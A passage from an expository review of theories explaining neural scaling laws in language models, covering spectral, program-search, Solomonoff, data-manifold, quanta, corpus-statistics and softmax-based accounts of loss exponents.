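In Maloney and colleagues' model, the power law breaks down once N or T exceeds the number of hidden features. They say that experiments on language models have not yet reached this regime, and that measuring the corresponding number for images or text would be very interesting. Under this model, a power law that has held so far indicates only that the number of hidden features is larger than any N or T tried.

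They also looked for the assumed pattern in real data. In small photographs and in Wikipedia text, the variances followed an approximate power law from about the tenth direction onwards. Each photograph has only 3,072 input numbers, so a linear map can't produce more than 3,072 directions. A random layer of neurons that set negative values to zero extended the power law beyond that number, with a slightly smaller exponent. This is how a network can keep benefiting from data after it has used up the simple correlations between pixels.

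Maloney and colleagues solve for the best coefficients exactly, ignoring the compute used in training, and they say that their model does not capture the scaling laws for limited compute. If we still count compute as N × T, the best split is N = T, and the error falls as C^(−r/2). Model and data then grow in equal proportion, as in Chinchilla, but we can't infer from this agreement how long gradient descent takes.

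### Where the spectral argument applies

The spectral argument is well supported for linear models with fixed features, and for very wide networks trained in small steps, which behave like them. Networks of ordinary width also change their features during training. Maloney and colleagues think this change is probably not essential for a power law, since their model produces one without it. But Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones, so the change does affect the exponent. We therefore can't infer a trained network's exponent from the prior it had before training.

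Even with fixed features, r depends on the data as well as the architecture. The directions and their variances depend on which inputs are common, so the same random network has different spectra on photographs and text. Power-law scaling of the loss may not require a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs, where the correlations had no power-law structure, and the loss still followed scaling laws.

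### Searching for a program

A power law can also arise from two exponentials. As a toy example, suppose a learner tests programs in order of length. There are 2^K programs of K bits, so reaching that length takes about 2^K steps. Suppose also that each extra bit multiplies the best program's excess loss by a constant factor below 1. Each doubling of the compute C then lets the learner reach programs one bit longer. If the factor is 2^(−1/6), or about 0.89, the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

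This would connect a prior that favours short programs to compute, but neither assumption fits language models. Training Chinchilla took about 2⁷⁹ operations. Even at one operation per program, an exhaustive search using that many operations would stop at programs of about 79 bits, or 10 bytes. The structure estimated from Chinchilla's loss curve is roughly 11 gigabytes. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that networks find compact algorithms, but it also says that gradient descent is nothing like enumerating programs.

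The second assumption fails because later bits reduce the loss less than earlier ones. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, the amount of structure learned grows as D^0.634 while the data term falls as D^(−0.366). The data term is then proportional to the amount learned to the power −0.577, so learning twice as much reduces it by only a third. Loss could still follow a power law in compute if the compute needed for training also grew as a power of the amount learned, because combining two power laws gives another power law, just as combining two exponentials does.

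When a network finds a short program, its error may fall suddenly. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. It trained on about 30 per cent of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, but its answers on the other pairs were no better than chance. Much later, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent within a few thousand steps. Over the same period, it developed a method of addition based on trigonometry. A smooth loss curve would require many such discoveries at different times, and this example shows only one.

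Exponential search times are more realistic for tasks where a program can check an answer, such as proving a theorem. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) build on Leonid Levin's 1973 search method, which runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. If the best solver for a task is a program of ℓ bits, the search takes at most about 2^ℓ times as long as that solver. Past experience can shorten the description of a good solver, and each bit saved halves the search time, so saving 20 bits makes the search about a million times faster. This result concerns the time needed to solve a new problem, not the loss of a model that predicts text.

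### A universal learner

Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, applied a form of Levin's search to learning methods. The universal learner takes n labelled examples and a time limit, and then follows four steps:

1. List the first ln n computer programs, ordered by length, and treat each as a learning method.
2. Run each one on 99 per cent of the examples until it finishes or reaches the time limit.
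3. Estimate the error of each resulting predictor on the remaining 1 per cent.
4. Output the predictor with the lowest estimated error.

Let G(n) be the error of any rival method that respects the time limit. Nakkiran proves that, for large enough n, the universal learner's error is at most

G(0.99n) + 15 × √(ln ln n / n)

If the rival's error falls as a power law with an exponent below 1/2, the universal learner's error falls with the same exponent and a coefficient within 1 per cent of the rival's. The universal learner needs no information about the task in advance, and its running time exceeds the limit only by a factor that grows slowly with n.

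The condition "for large enough n" makes the method useless in practice. The learner tries program number k only when n exceeds e^k, so it needs about 10⁴³⁴ examples to reach a good method at position 1,000 in the list. With 1.4 trillion examples, it would try only the first 27 programs. The second term in the bound would then be only 0.00002, but almost certainly none of those 27 programs would be useful.

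The "no free lunch" theorems show that, for any learner and any fixed number of examples, there is a task on which the learner does badly. Nakkiran's result is compatible with them because it fixes the task first and then lets the number of examples grow. It also compares the learner only with methods that a computer can run.

The universal learner does not explain why power laws arise, because its exponent is that of the best method it finds. Its prior is just a list of programs in order of length, yet it eventually matches the best exponent on every task. A good limiting exponent therefore seems to be weak evidence of a good prior. The quality of the prior determines how many examples the learner needs before it reaches that exponent.

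### Solomonoff's bound

Under Solomonoff's prior, a program of K bits that describes the source of the data has a weight of at least 2^(−K). Solomonoff's predictor averages over all programs, so the probability it assigns to any sequence is at least 2^(−K) times the source's. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss exceeds the source's by at most K ln 2 nats, or about 0.69K, however long the sequence is. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is 693 nats, so the average excess over a million tokens is at most 0.0007 nats per token.

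The bound applies to the total excess, so the excess on each token does not have to fall smoothly. Suppose a very short program predicts the first million tokens, and the text then changes so that only a longer program works. The excess would be close to zero before the change and jump when it came, but the total would stay within the bound.

Language models train on collections of documents, not on one long sequence. Joining the documents can add misleading patterns, for example if they are in alphabetical order. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) deals with this by giving a probability to every universal computer and updating them with each document. The complexity of the process that generated the documents again limits the total excess, so the average excess tends to zero as the collection grows. As with the original bound, a badly chosen starting point can make this bound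 arbitrarily large.

The guarantee is weaker if only part of the sequence follows a rule and the rest is arbitrary. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study predictions only at the positions that a pattern determines. They bound the sum of the errors there, each raised to a power above 1, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. It grows only polynomially if the sequence alternates between arbitrary strings and the output of a fixed function applied to them, and the function's running time has a computable limit.

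### When a power law has to bend

The area under a power law with a data exponent β below 1 grows without limit, as n^(1 − β). Solomonoff's total is bounded, so an ideal learner cannot follow such a curve forever if the source has a finite description and the source's own loss stays at the floor.

The conflict would arise when the area under the data term reached the limit for a source of a given size. The table gives the number of tokens at which this would happen, using the refitted Chinchilla constants.

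| Shortest description of the source | Tokens by which an ideal learner's curve must bend |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 7 billion |
| 10 gigabytes | 250 billion |
| 100 gigabytes | 9 trillion |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 360 trillion |

The bound is in terms of the number of predictions, so we first convert the scaling curve from compute to data. On the compute-optimal curve, the number of tokens D grows as C^0.487 and the excess loss falls as C^(−0.178). The excess loss therefore falls as D^(−0.366), the same exponent as before, and the conflict remains.

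*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) describes an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Each token contains a question's number and its yes-or-no answer. Some questions come up far more often than others, and a coin toss fixes each answer permanently. An answer is therefore unpredictable the first time its question appears, but certain afterwards. Because there are infinitely many questions, rare new ones keep appearing, and the loss in excess of the source's own follows a power law forever.

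A short program can imitate this source by tossing a coin for each new question and storing the result. The program's own predictions are also no better than chance on new questions, so its loss starts above the floor and approaches it as a power law. Solomonoff's bound therefore still holds. A lasting power law conflicts with a short description only if that description already contains every fact that the source will reuse. Text resembles the Santa Fe process in that it repeats names, dates and events that no short program could work out in advance.

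### A complex source or a limited learner

A loss curve that has not levelled off may mean that the source contains a great deal to learn. Achille and Soatto argue that scaling laws would level off at the complexity of the source if that complexity were limited. They treat it as effectively unlimited because measured curves have not levelled off. They also take the regular trends as a sign that models learn nearly as well as possible.

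The second step is doubtful, because a learner with limited compute can produce the same curve even when the source is simple. Bushnaq gives a version of Solomonoff's bound for a learner that considers only programs within fixed limits on time and memory. The learner's total loss exceeds that of any such program by at most the program's length. If no program within those limits predicts as well as the source, the bound only limits the learner's loss relative to an imperfect program.

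Suppose that longer programs within the limits approximate the source better, and that the best K-bit program has an excess loss per token proportional to K^(−q). The bound on the total excess over n tokens is then the sum of a term proportional to K and one proportional to n × K^(−q). The K that minimizes this bound grows as n^(1/(1 + q)), and the bound per token then falls as n^(−q/(1 + q)). With q = 0.577, the exponent is 0.366, the refitted value for Chinchilla. This power law would last for as long as longer programs continued to help, even if the source had a very short description that took too long to run.

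Games are examples of simple sources with much to learn. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned board games only by playing against itself. The rules and the training method are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the result contains almost no information beyond them. Yet the trained networks are large and play better than any human. With unlimited compute, a player could work out the best moves from the rules, but a real network has to learn many patterns to use in place of that calculation.

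More computing power does not fully close the gap between real learners and the ideal. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that any computable predictor able to learn all sequences up to a moderate complexity must itself be complex, even with unlimited data and time. The difficulty comes from sequences that take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Efficient versions of Solomonoff's method need further assumptions. For example, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) assumes that a computer can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit.

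If a new training method or a larger compute budget lowers the excess loss on the same training tokens, the old curve was partly due to the learner. Finzi and colleagues' step-by-step networks for rule 54 are an example. If no such change helps, we still can't tell whether the source is complex or a better method has yet to be found.

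## Explanations from the structure of the data

Hestness and colleagues found that the exponent of a loss curve depends more on the task than on the network's architecture. Several theories have since derived the exponent from the data, but they differ on which property of the data matters: the number of ways the inputs vary, how often each fact or skill comes up, or the distance over which words in a text affect one another. Beren Millidge's essay *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* likewise traces scaling laws to the structure of natural data rather than to anything special about networks.

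### Cutting a surface into cells

A simple way to approximate the function f(x) = x between 0 and 1 is to cut the interval into equal pieces and use one constant on each. With 10 pieces, the average squared error is 0.00083. With 20 pieces, it is 0.00021, a quarter as much. Halving the width of the pieces takes four times as many pieces on a square and 2^d times as many in d dimensions.

In general, N cells of width s fill a d-dimensional cube of side 1 when N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). If the function has a limited slope, a constant misses it by at most an amount proportional to s. The squared error is then proportional to s², or

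N^(−2/d)

A linear piece in each cell can follow the slope and misses only the curvature. Its error is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, or

N^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, apply this argument to neural networks, with N as the number of parameters. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, compute piecewise linear functions, so the second formula should hold. The excess cross-entropy has the same exponent because it is proportional to the square of the errors in the predicted probabilities when those errors are small.

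The intrinsic dimension d is usually much smaller than the number of input values. A small photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but most combinations of those numbers look like static, and realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a trained network maps its inputs to a surface, the data manifold, which keeps only the variation relevant to the task. The dimension d is the number of independent directions on that surface.

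| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent, constant pieces | Exponent, linear pieces | Parameters needed to halve the error, linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 53 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 9,700 times |

This theory would explain why different architectures have similar exponents, provided that they find surfaces of the same dimension. It would also explain why a power law can last for many orders of magnitude. When d is large, even a modest improvement in resolution takes an enormous number of extra parameters, so the network can grow a great deal before it runs out of detail to learn.

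### Testing the dimension formula

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the formula on functions whose dimension they could control. A "teacher" network with random weights computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs. "Student" networks of many sizes then learned to imitate the teacher from an unlimited supply of examples.

To measure the intrinsic dimension, they recorded the activity of each student's last hidden layer for 12,000 inputs and treated each record as a point in space. They then compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.008 in 90. The measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent, for both cross-entropy and squared error. It grew by only about 10 per cent from the smallest student to the largest.

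Two further experiments tested the reasoning behind the formula. If the loss is the error raised to the power p, the exponent should be 2p/d, and this held for students of a teacher with about 7 dimensions. In the other experiment, the teacher was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the larger part. The students could apparently learn each part separately, so the task was easier than the dimension of the whole surface suggested.

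Simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, also matched the formula well. The power laws were less clear on three other image datasets, partly because the networks overfitted, meaning they did better on their training images than on new ones.

The formula fits language much less well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates the dimension. The tokens of a single passage had a dimension of only about 7, so one number may not describe the surface.

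Sharma and Kaplan had allowed for such a mismatch by treating 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with special structure can be easier to fit than a generic one. With 90 dimensions the limit is 0.044, and Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 is above it. However, the limit applies to the excess loss, and Kaplan's exponent describes the total loss. The refitted Chinchilla formula has an exponent of 0.348 for parameters, which corresponds to only 11.5 dimensions. Language could still have 90 dimensions in total if it split into separate problems of about 12 dimensions or fewer, but this is an extra assumption. Without it, the theory does little to predict the exponent for language.

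### Learning common items first

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives a power law from a toy model without any geometry. The learner sees a sequence of labelled items and memorises every label. It gets an item wrong exactly when the item is new, so its error is the probability that the next item is new.

Suppose that item number i turns up with a probability proportional to i^(−(α + 1)), where α is a positive number that describes the data. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every item with a probability above 1/n. These are the items up to a rank of about n^(1/(α + 1)). The items beyond any rank m have a total probability proportional to m^(−α), so the error is proportional to

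n^(−α/(α + 1))

For α = 1, we can give item i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which makes the first three probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The items beyond rank m then have a total probability of 1/(m + 1). After 100 examples, the learner has probably seen the items up to about rank 10, and the rest have a total probability of 1/11, or 0.09. After 10,000 examples, it has probably seen the items up to about rank 100, and the rest have a total probability of 0.01. A hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of about 10, so the exponent is 1/2. Hutter's more careful calculation gives an error of 0.886/√n, which is 0.089 after 100 examples and 0.0089 after 10,000.

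The formula has the same form as the spectral argument's result for noisy data in the previous section, but the mechanism is different. To match the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.366 for data, α would have to be 0.577, the same value needed for the corresponding parameter in the spectral argument.

Some other distributions also produce power laws, but with too large an exponent. If the probabilities fall exponentially with i, the error still falls as about 1/n. If there are finitely many items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially instead. In Hutter's model, we can therefore infer little about the data from a power law alone, but an exponent well below 1 implies a long list of rare items.

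The items in this model cannot simply be words, because a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which corresponds to α = 0 and a learning-curve exponent of zero. Hutter tried the model on about 20,000 words from one book, more than half of which appeared only once. The learning curve was close to a power law at first and then fell faster, because the list of words was finite.

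Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. The learner never generalizes from one item to a similar one, and the model does not include network size or compute.

### Skills as discrete units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extend the idea from items to skills. They suppose that everything a language model learns is made up of indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a method of continuing a numbered list. In their model, each prediction depends on one quantum, and the probability that it is the kth most useful one is proportional to k^(−(α + 1)). Networks learn the most useful quanta first.

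A network that has learned the first n quanta still does badly wherever it needs one of the others, so its excess loss is proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is α. If the network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, the n it can reach with D examples is proportional to D^(1/(α + 1)). The exponent for data is then α/(α + 1), the same as Hutter's.

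The model therefore ties the two exponents together, so it can be tested without identifying any quanta. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 for parameters implies one of 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. Kaplan's 0.076 implies 0.071, compared with a measured 0.095. In both cases, the model predicts slower learning from data than was measured. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In a variant where skills are learned one after another, the exponents for parameters and steps are equal. This seems closer to published results, although it does not fully describe scaling either.

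The quanta model also implies a compute exponent of α/(α + 2), which is 0.148 when α = 0.348. With that α, learning twice as many quanta takes twice the parameters and 2^1.348, or about 2.5, times the data. That requires about 5.1 times the compute and reduces the excess loss by 21 per cent. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a compute exponent of 0.178.

### Looking for quanta

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with exactly the structure their model assumes. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35 per cent of the examples and the hundredth most common about 1 in 1,800.

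Networks learned each subtask suddenly, at a different network size or amount of data. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly and roughly followed the predicted power laws, with exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. Sudden gains in many separate skills can therefore produce a smooth loss curve.

The pattern was less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues studied the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at a particular model size. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those predictions use many quanta. A smooth process could also produce this gradual improvement.

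They also tried to find the quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then grouped the tokens with similar effects. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank according to the same power law as the frequencies. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 and estimated its uncertainty to be at least 0.2. Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083 for parameters predicts a slope of −1.083. That exponent came from a fit without a floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that adding one nearly doubles it, which changes the predicted slope to about −1.16. The measurement is consistent with both predictions.

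In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive both the quanta and the data manifold from one model. It uses percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when random links join neighbouring points. Near a critical density of links, there are many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and a network can learn each one as a separate skill. Above that density, one cluster contains most of the points, and the network's main task is to approximate a function across it, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. Brill tested the model on artificial data from percolation simulations, which leaves open the empirical question of whether language resembles many clusters or a single large one.

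### Predicting the exponent from text

The theories so far depend on quantities that are hard to measure in text. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart instead predict the data exponent from two statistics of a corpus, with no free parameters.

The first statistic is how much extra context helps predict the next token. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit as n^(−g). The second is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues compare how often each pair of vocabulary entries occurs n places apart with how often it would by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens as n^(−c).

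A learner with D training tokens can estimate these correlations only to within a random error of about 1/√D. It can detect a correlation across n tokens only if n^(−c) is larger than 1/√D, so its useful context extends to about

n = D^(1/(2c))

If the learner quickly makes good use of everything within that range, its excess loss is about what remains at that context length. Substituting this n into n^(−g) gives

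excess loss ∝ D^(−g/(2c))

For example, with g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, ten times more data extends the useful context by a factor of 3.7 and lowers the excess loss by 35 per cent.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They obtained c by counting pairs of tokens. They could not obtain g by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Instead, they trained models on increasingly large training sets and recorded the loss at each context length until the losses for short contexts stopped changing. On TinyStories, several kinds of model converged to the same curve, including one that looks up matching passages instead of using a neural network, which suggests that g is a property of the text.

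They measured the data exponent by training transformers from scratch on different amounts of text and fitting the lowest losses. The measured rows below give 95 per cent intervals for fits to the first 5, 8 or 12 points of each curve.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
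| Measured, 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The agreement is good, although the measured exponent for TinyStories falls as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the useful context approaches the longest context the model can read, which may explain the fall. The prediction for WikiText is less certain than the small error on g suggests, because g comes from only three context lengths.

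The theory also predicts that the separate learning curves for each context length should coincide if we divide the amount of data by n^(2c) and multiply the loss by n^g. The curves approximately coincided on both datasets, and the match became visibly worse when c moved outside its measured range. One exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with c at about 0.65. The formula would then give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall learning curve was still compatible with 0.185.

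These exponents describe the slope of the total loss rather than the excess loss, so they are not comparable with the Chinchilla values of 0.285 and 0.366. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithms of total losses for both g and the learning curves, so their comparison of the two is consistent.

### Which learners the formula covers

The prediction uses only statistics of the text, but it holds only for learners that quickly learn whatever lies within their useful context. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, where the loss approached its limit faster than the formula's exponent would give. They expect shallow networks and methods with fixed features to learn more slowly and have smaller exponents. In artificial languages with a simple hierarchy, convolutional networks can do better than the formula predicts, because they apply the same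 pattern detector at every position. The data therefore appear to set one exponent for a broad class of architectures, but a sufficiently different learner could have a different one.

The tests were also small, with models of up to about 600 million parameters and a useful context of only a few tens of tokens, enough for syntax and perhaps a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism limits models that train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

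### Hilberg's law

The assumption that entropy falls as a power of the context length is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis, named after the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg. Under this hypothesis, the entropy of a text is the sum of a term proportional to its length and a smaller term that grows as a power of the length. Dębowski connects the hypothesis to the frequencies of words and facts through a chain of derivations, and the Santa Fe process from the previous section illustrates them.

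Suppose question k in this process comes up with probability proportional to k^(−(α + 1)). By the same reasoning as in Hutter's model, n tokens contain about n^(1/(α + 1)) different questions. This slow growth in the number of distinct items is known as Heaps' law. A coin toss decides each answer, so every new question adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy of the text. The total entropy is the sum of a term proportional to n and a term proportional to n^(1/(α + 1)), as in Hilberg's hypothesis.

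As with predictive information, the excess loss on the next token is the amount by which this second part grows when that token is added. It is proportional to n^(−α/(α + 1)), which is again Hutter's formula. With α = 1, quadrupling the text doubles the number of questions seen and halves the excess loss per token.

This calculation assumes that the learner can use all the earlier text perfectly. If that were true of language models, their data exponent would be g, which is 0.325 for TinyStories. The predicted exponent is smaller, 0.185, because models need more training text to learn to use more distant tokens. With c = 0.88, doubling the useful context takes 3.4 times as much training text.

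Dębowski notes that no one has yet derived the scaling law for compute. The entropy of a text does not depend on how many operations a learner performs, so deriving a compute exponent from a data exponent requires an assumption about the learner. Michaud and colleagues, for example, assume that every quantum takes the same number of parameters.

### Power laws without power-law data

All of these theories except Sharma and Kaplan's start from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues remove it in their experiments with random walks. Their simplest dataset comes from a graph of 8,192 points in which random links join about 53,000 pairs. A walker moves from each point to one of its neighbours, chosen with equal probability, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next point. Most points have a similar number of neighbours, about 13 on average, and correlations along the walk decay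 exponentially. The data also have no obvious manifold, because each point is a separate token.

The excess loss still followed a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Barkeshli and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on datasets that were progressively more like language. They generated text first from a table of how often one token follows another in a web corpus, then from transformers with one or two layers trained on that corpus, and finally used the corpus itself.

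| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | – |
| Graph with power-law connections | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Pairs of successive tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 | 5.40 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 4.04 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.81 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 3.18 |

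In the second row, the number of neighbours per point follows a power law, so a few points have very many. This barely changed the exponent for data. Over the last four rows, the floor falls as the text becomes more predictable from its context. The exponent for parameters also falls, from 0.98 to 0.50, and the exponent for data falls by less.

The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not. Hutter's model is an earlier example, since it produces a 1/n curve even for exponentially distributed items. Hutter also conjectured that exponents other than 1/2 and 1 require data of unlimited complexity. But the random graph is finite, and the measured exponent of 0.75 suggests that a finite source can also produce an exponent between 1/2 and 1, at least over the range of the experiment.

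The random graph also shows that the data alone do not determine the exponent. The simplest way to learn the walk is to count how often each point follows every other point. Barkeshli and colleagues calculate that the excess loss of this method falls as 1/D once there is enough data. For this graph, the excess loss is about 49,000/D, or 0.005 nats after 10 million steps. Transformers trained on the same kind of walk had an exponent of 0.75. The difference must come from the network or its training, unless the transformers had too little data to reach the 1/D stage.

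A weaker form of the data view still holds despite these results. The structure of the data affects how fast the loss falls, whether or not that structure follows a power law. When the training data changed from pairs of tokens to web text, the exponent for parameters halved, with the same network design and training settings.

The evidence from the graphs also has limits. On a larger graph with 50,000 points and 2 million links, the exponents were 2.44 for parameters and 1.36 for data. The data exponent is steeper than counting would give, and the power law fitted only about three to eight times better than an exponential. These curves may describe a temporary stage in which the networks are still learning how to do the task. The graph results also depended more than the language results on a careful search for good training settings. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small models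 often fail because training does not find a good solution, rather than because they cannot represent one. Choosing the best training method separately for each model size could, in principle, remove the power law in parameters.

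## Whether the exponent reveals the complexity of the model space

When excess loss falls slowly with compute, one possible reason is that the network is searching a very complex set of functions. Inferring that complexity from the exponent requires four premises:

1. The excess loss follows a power law above a correctly estimated floor.
2. The compute exponent can be traced back to an exponent for data or parameters.
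3. The network learns about as fast as its model space allows.
4. Nothing except the model space sets the exponent.

The measured curve is close to a power law, but its loss floor is uncertain, and the compute exponent alone does not determine the exponents for data and parameters. The last two premises are the weakest. Changing the training, data or architecture can change the exponent, sometimes without changing the model space.

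### An uncertain floor

Program code is an extreme example of how much the exponent depends on the floor. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Code*, 2025) trained 117 models on code and fitted both the Chinchilla formula and the Farseer formula, in which the data exponent changes with model size. The average errors were similar, at 1.03 per cent for Chinchilla and 0.82 per cent for Farseer, but the floor was 0.22 nats in the Chinchilla fit and zero in the Farseer fit.

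A larger run then reached a loss of 0.254 nats. The excess loss is 0.034 nats if the floor is Chinchilla's, but the full 0.254 nats if the floor is zero. The local exponent is the log-log slope of the total loss divided by the fraction of the loss that is excess, so it is about seven times larger with the Chinchilla floor than with a floor of zero.

The Farseer fit is slightly better, but its floor is zero because the formula has no constant term. Real code contains names and comments that nobody could predict with certainty, so the true floor for code must be above zero.

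### From compute back to data and parameters

On the compute-optimal curve, 1/a = 1/α + 1/β, where a, α and β are the exponents for compute, parameters and data. A compute exponent of 1/6 could come from parameter and data exponents of 1/3 and 1/3, 1/4 and 1/2, or 1/5 and 1. A model with a fixed number of regular parameters would have a data exponent of 1, so these cases have very different implications for complexity.

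The fits for code and text show the same problem. For code, the Chinchilla formula gives exponents of 0.485 for parameters and 0.298 for data. For text, the refitted constants give 0.348 and 0.366. Despite these differences, the compute exponents are nearly the same, at 0.185 for code and 0.178 for text.

Knowing both exponents does not reveal the complexity of the model space either. If the difficulty came from fitting a smooth function of d inputs with s derivatives, the parameter exponent would be 2s/d and the data exponent 2s/(2s + d), so both would give the same ratio of d to s. For text, the parameter exponent implies a ratio of 5.7 and the data exponent 3.5. For code, the ratios are 4.1 and 4.7, so a single measure of complexity doesn't quite fit either pair.

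### How softmax slows training

Liu and Gore propose that three general mechanisms determine the exponents of current language models, regardless of the details of the data. One mechanism concerns training time.

The last layer of a language model gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. For one token to get nearly all the probability, its logit must be much larger than the others. The next token in a text is often nearly certain, so training has to produce large logits.

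Suppose that the network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase the overall size of its logits, b. In most contexts one token leads clearly and the loss is tiny. The remaining loss comes from contexts where two tokens are nearly tied. A larger b turns more of these near-ties into clear leads, and the share that remains is proportional to 1/b. The rest of the derivation takes three steps:

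- The loss is proportional to 1/b, so its slope with respect to b is proportional to 1/b².
- Gradient descent increases b at a rate proportional to that slope, so b³ grows in proportion to training time.
- The loss therefore falls as the training time to the power −1/3.

Doubling b halves the loss, but it takes eight times as long.

In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a single "student" layer, with 32 inputs and 128 outputs, to match the probabilities of a teacher layer with fixed random weights. When the teacher's probabilities were fairly even, the loss fell roughly exponentially. When they were strongly peaked, it fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3. The power law holds only while the student's logits are large but still much smaller than the teacher's. The exponent was also about 1/3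 when they added more layers, gave the data a power-law structure, or trained a network to classify handwritten digits.

This experiment is a counterexample to the premise that a network learns as fast as its model space allows. The student had only 4,096 weights and received the teacher's exact probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between any two of those probabilities is a linear function of the input, so 32 independent inputs are enough to determine the teacher's function exactly. The first training batch contained 1,024 inputs, so the information needed to identify the function was available from the start. The student's slow progress was therefore due to gradient descent.

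Evidence also suggests that language models are in the range where the law applies. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' floor, Liu and colleagues put the entropy of text at no more than 1.69 nats per token. Logits drawn from a bell curve would need a standard deviation of about 6.9 to give such peaked predictions, which is above the 4.6 or so where the power law should begin. In the Pythia models, the logits at first grew with an exponent close to 1/3, as predicted, but later stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The researchers think the weights were by then changing direction instead of size, but they have only an informal argument for why this should give the same exponent.

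Most language models are trained on each piece of text once, so the amount of data is roughly proportional to training time. If so, the exponent for data is also 1/3.

### Width and depth

The second mechanism depends on a network's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Networks represent many more features than this list has entries, which is called superposition. Three dimensions can hold only three mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores six features in them, some of the features' directions must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others.

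In an m-dimensional space, the squared overlaps of a unit vector with m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction is 1/m on average. If the error from overlap is proportional to the squared overlap, doubling the width m halves this part of the loss.

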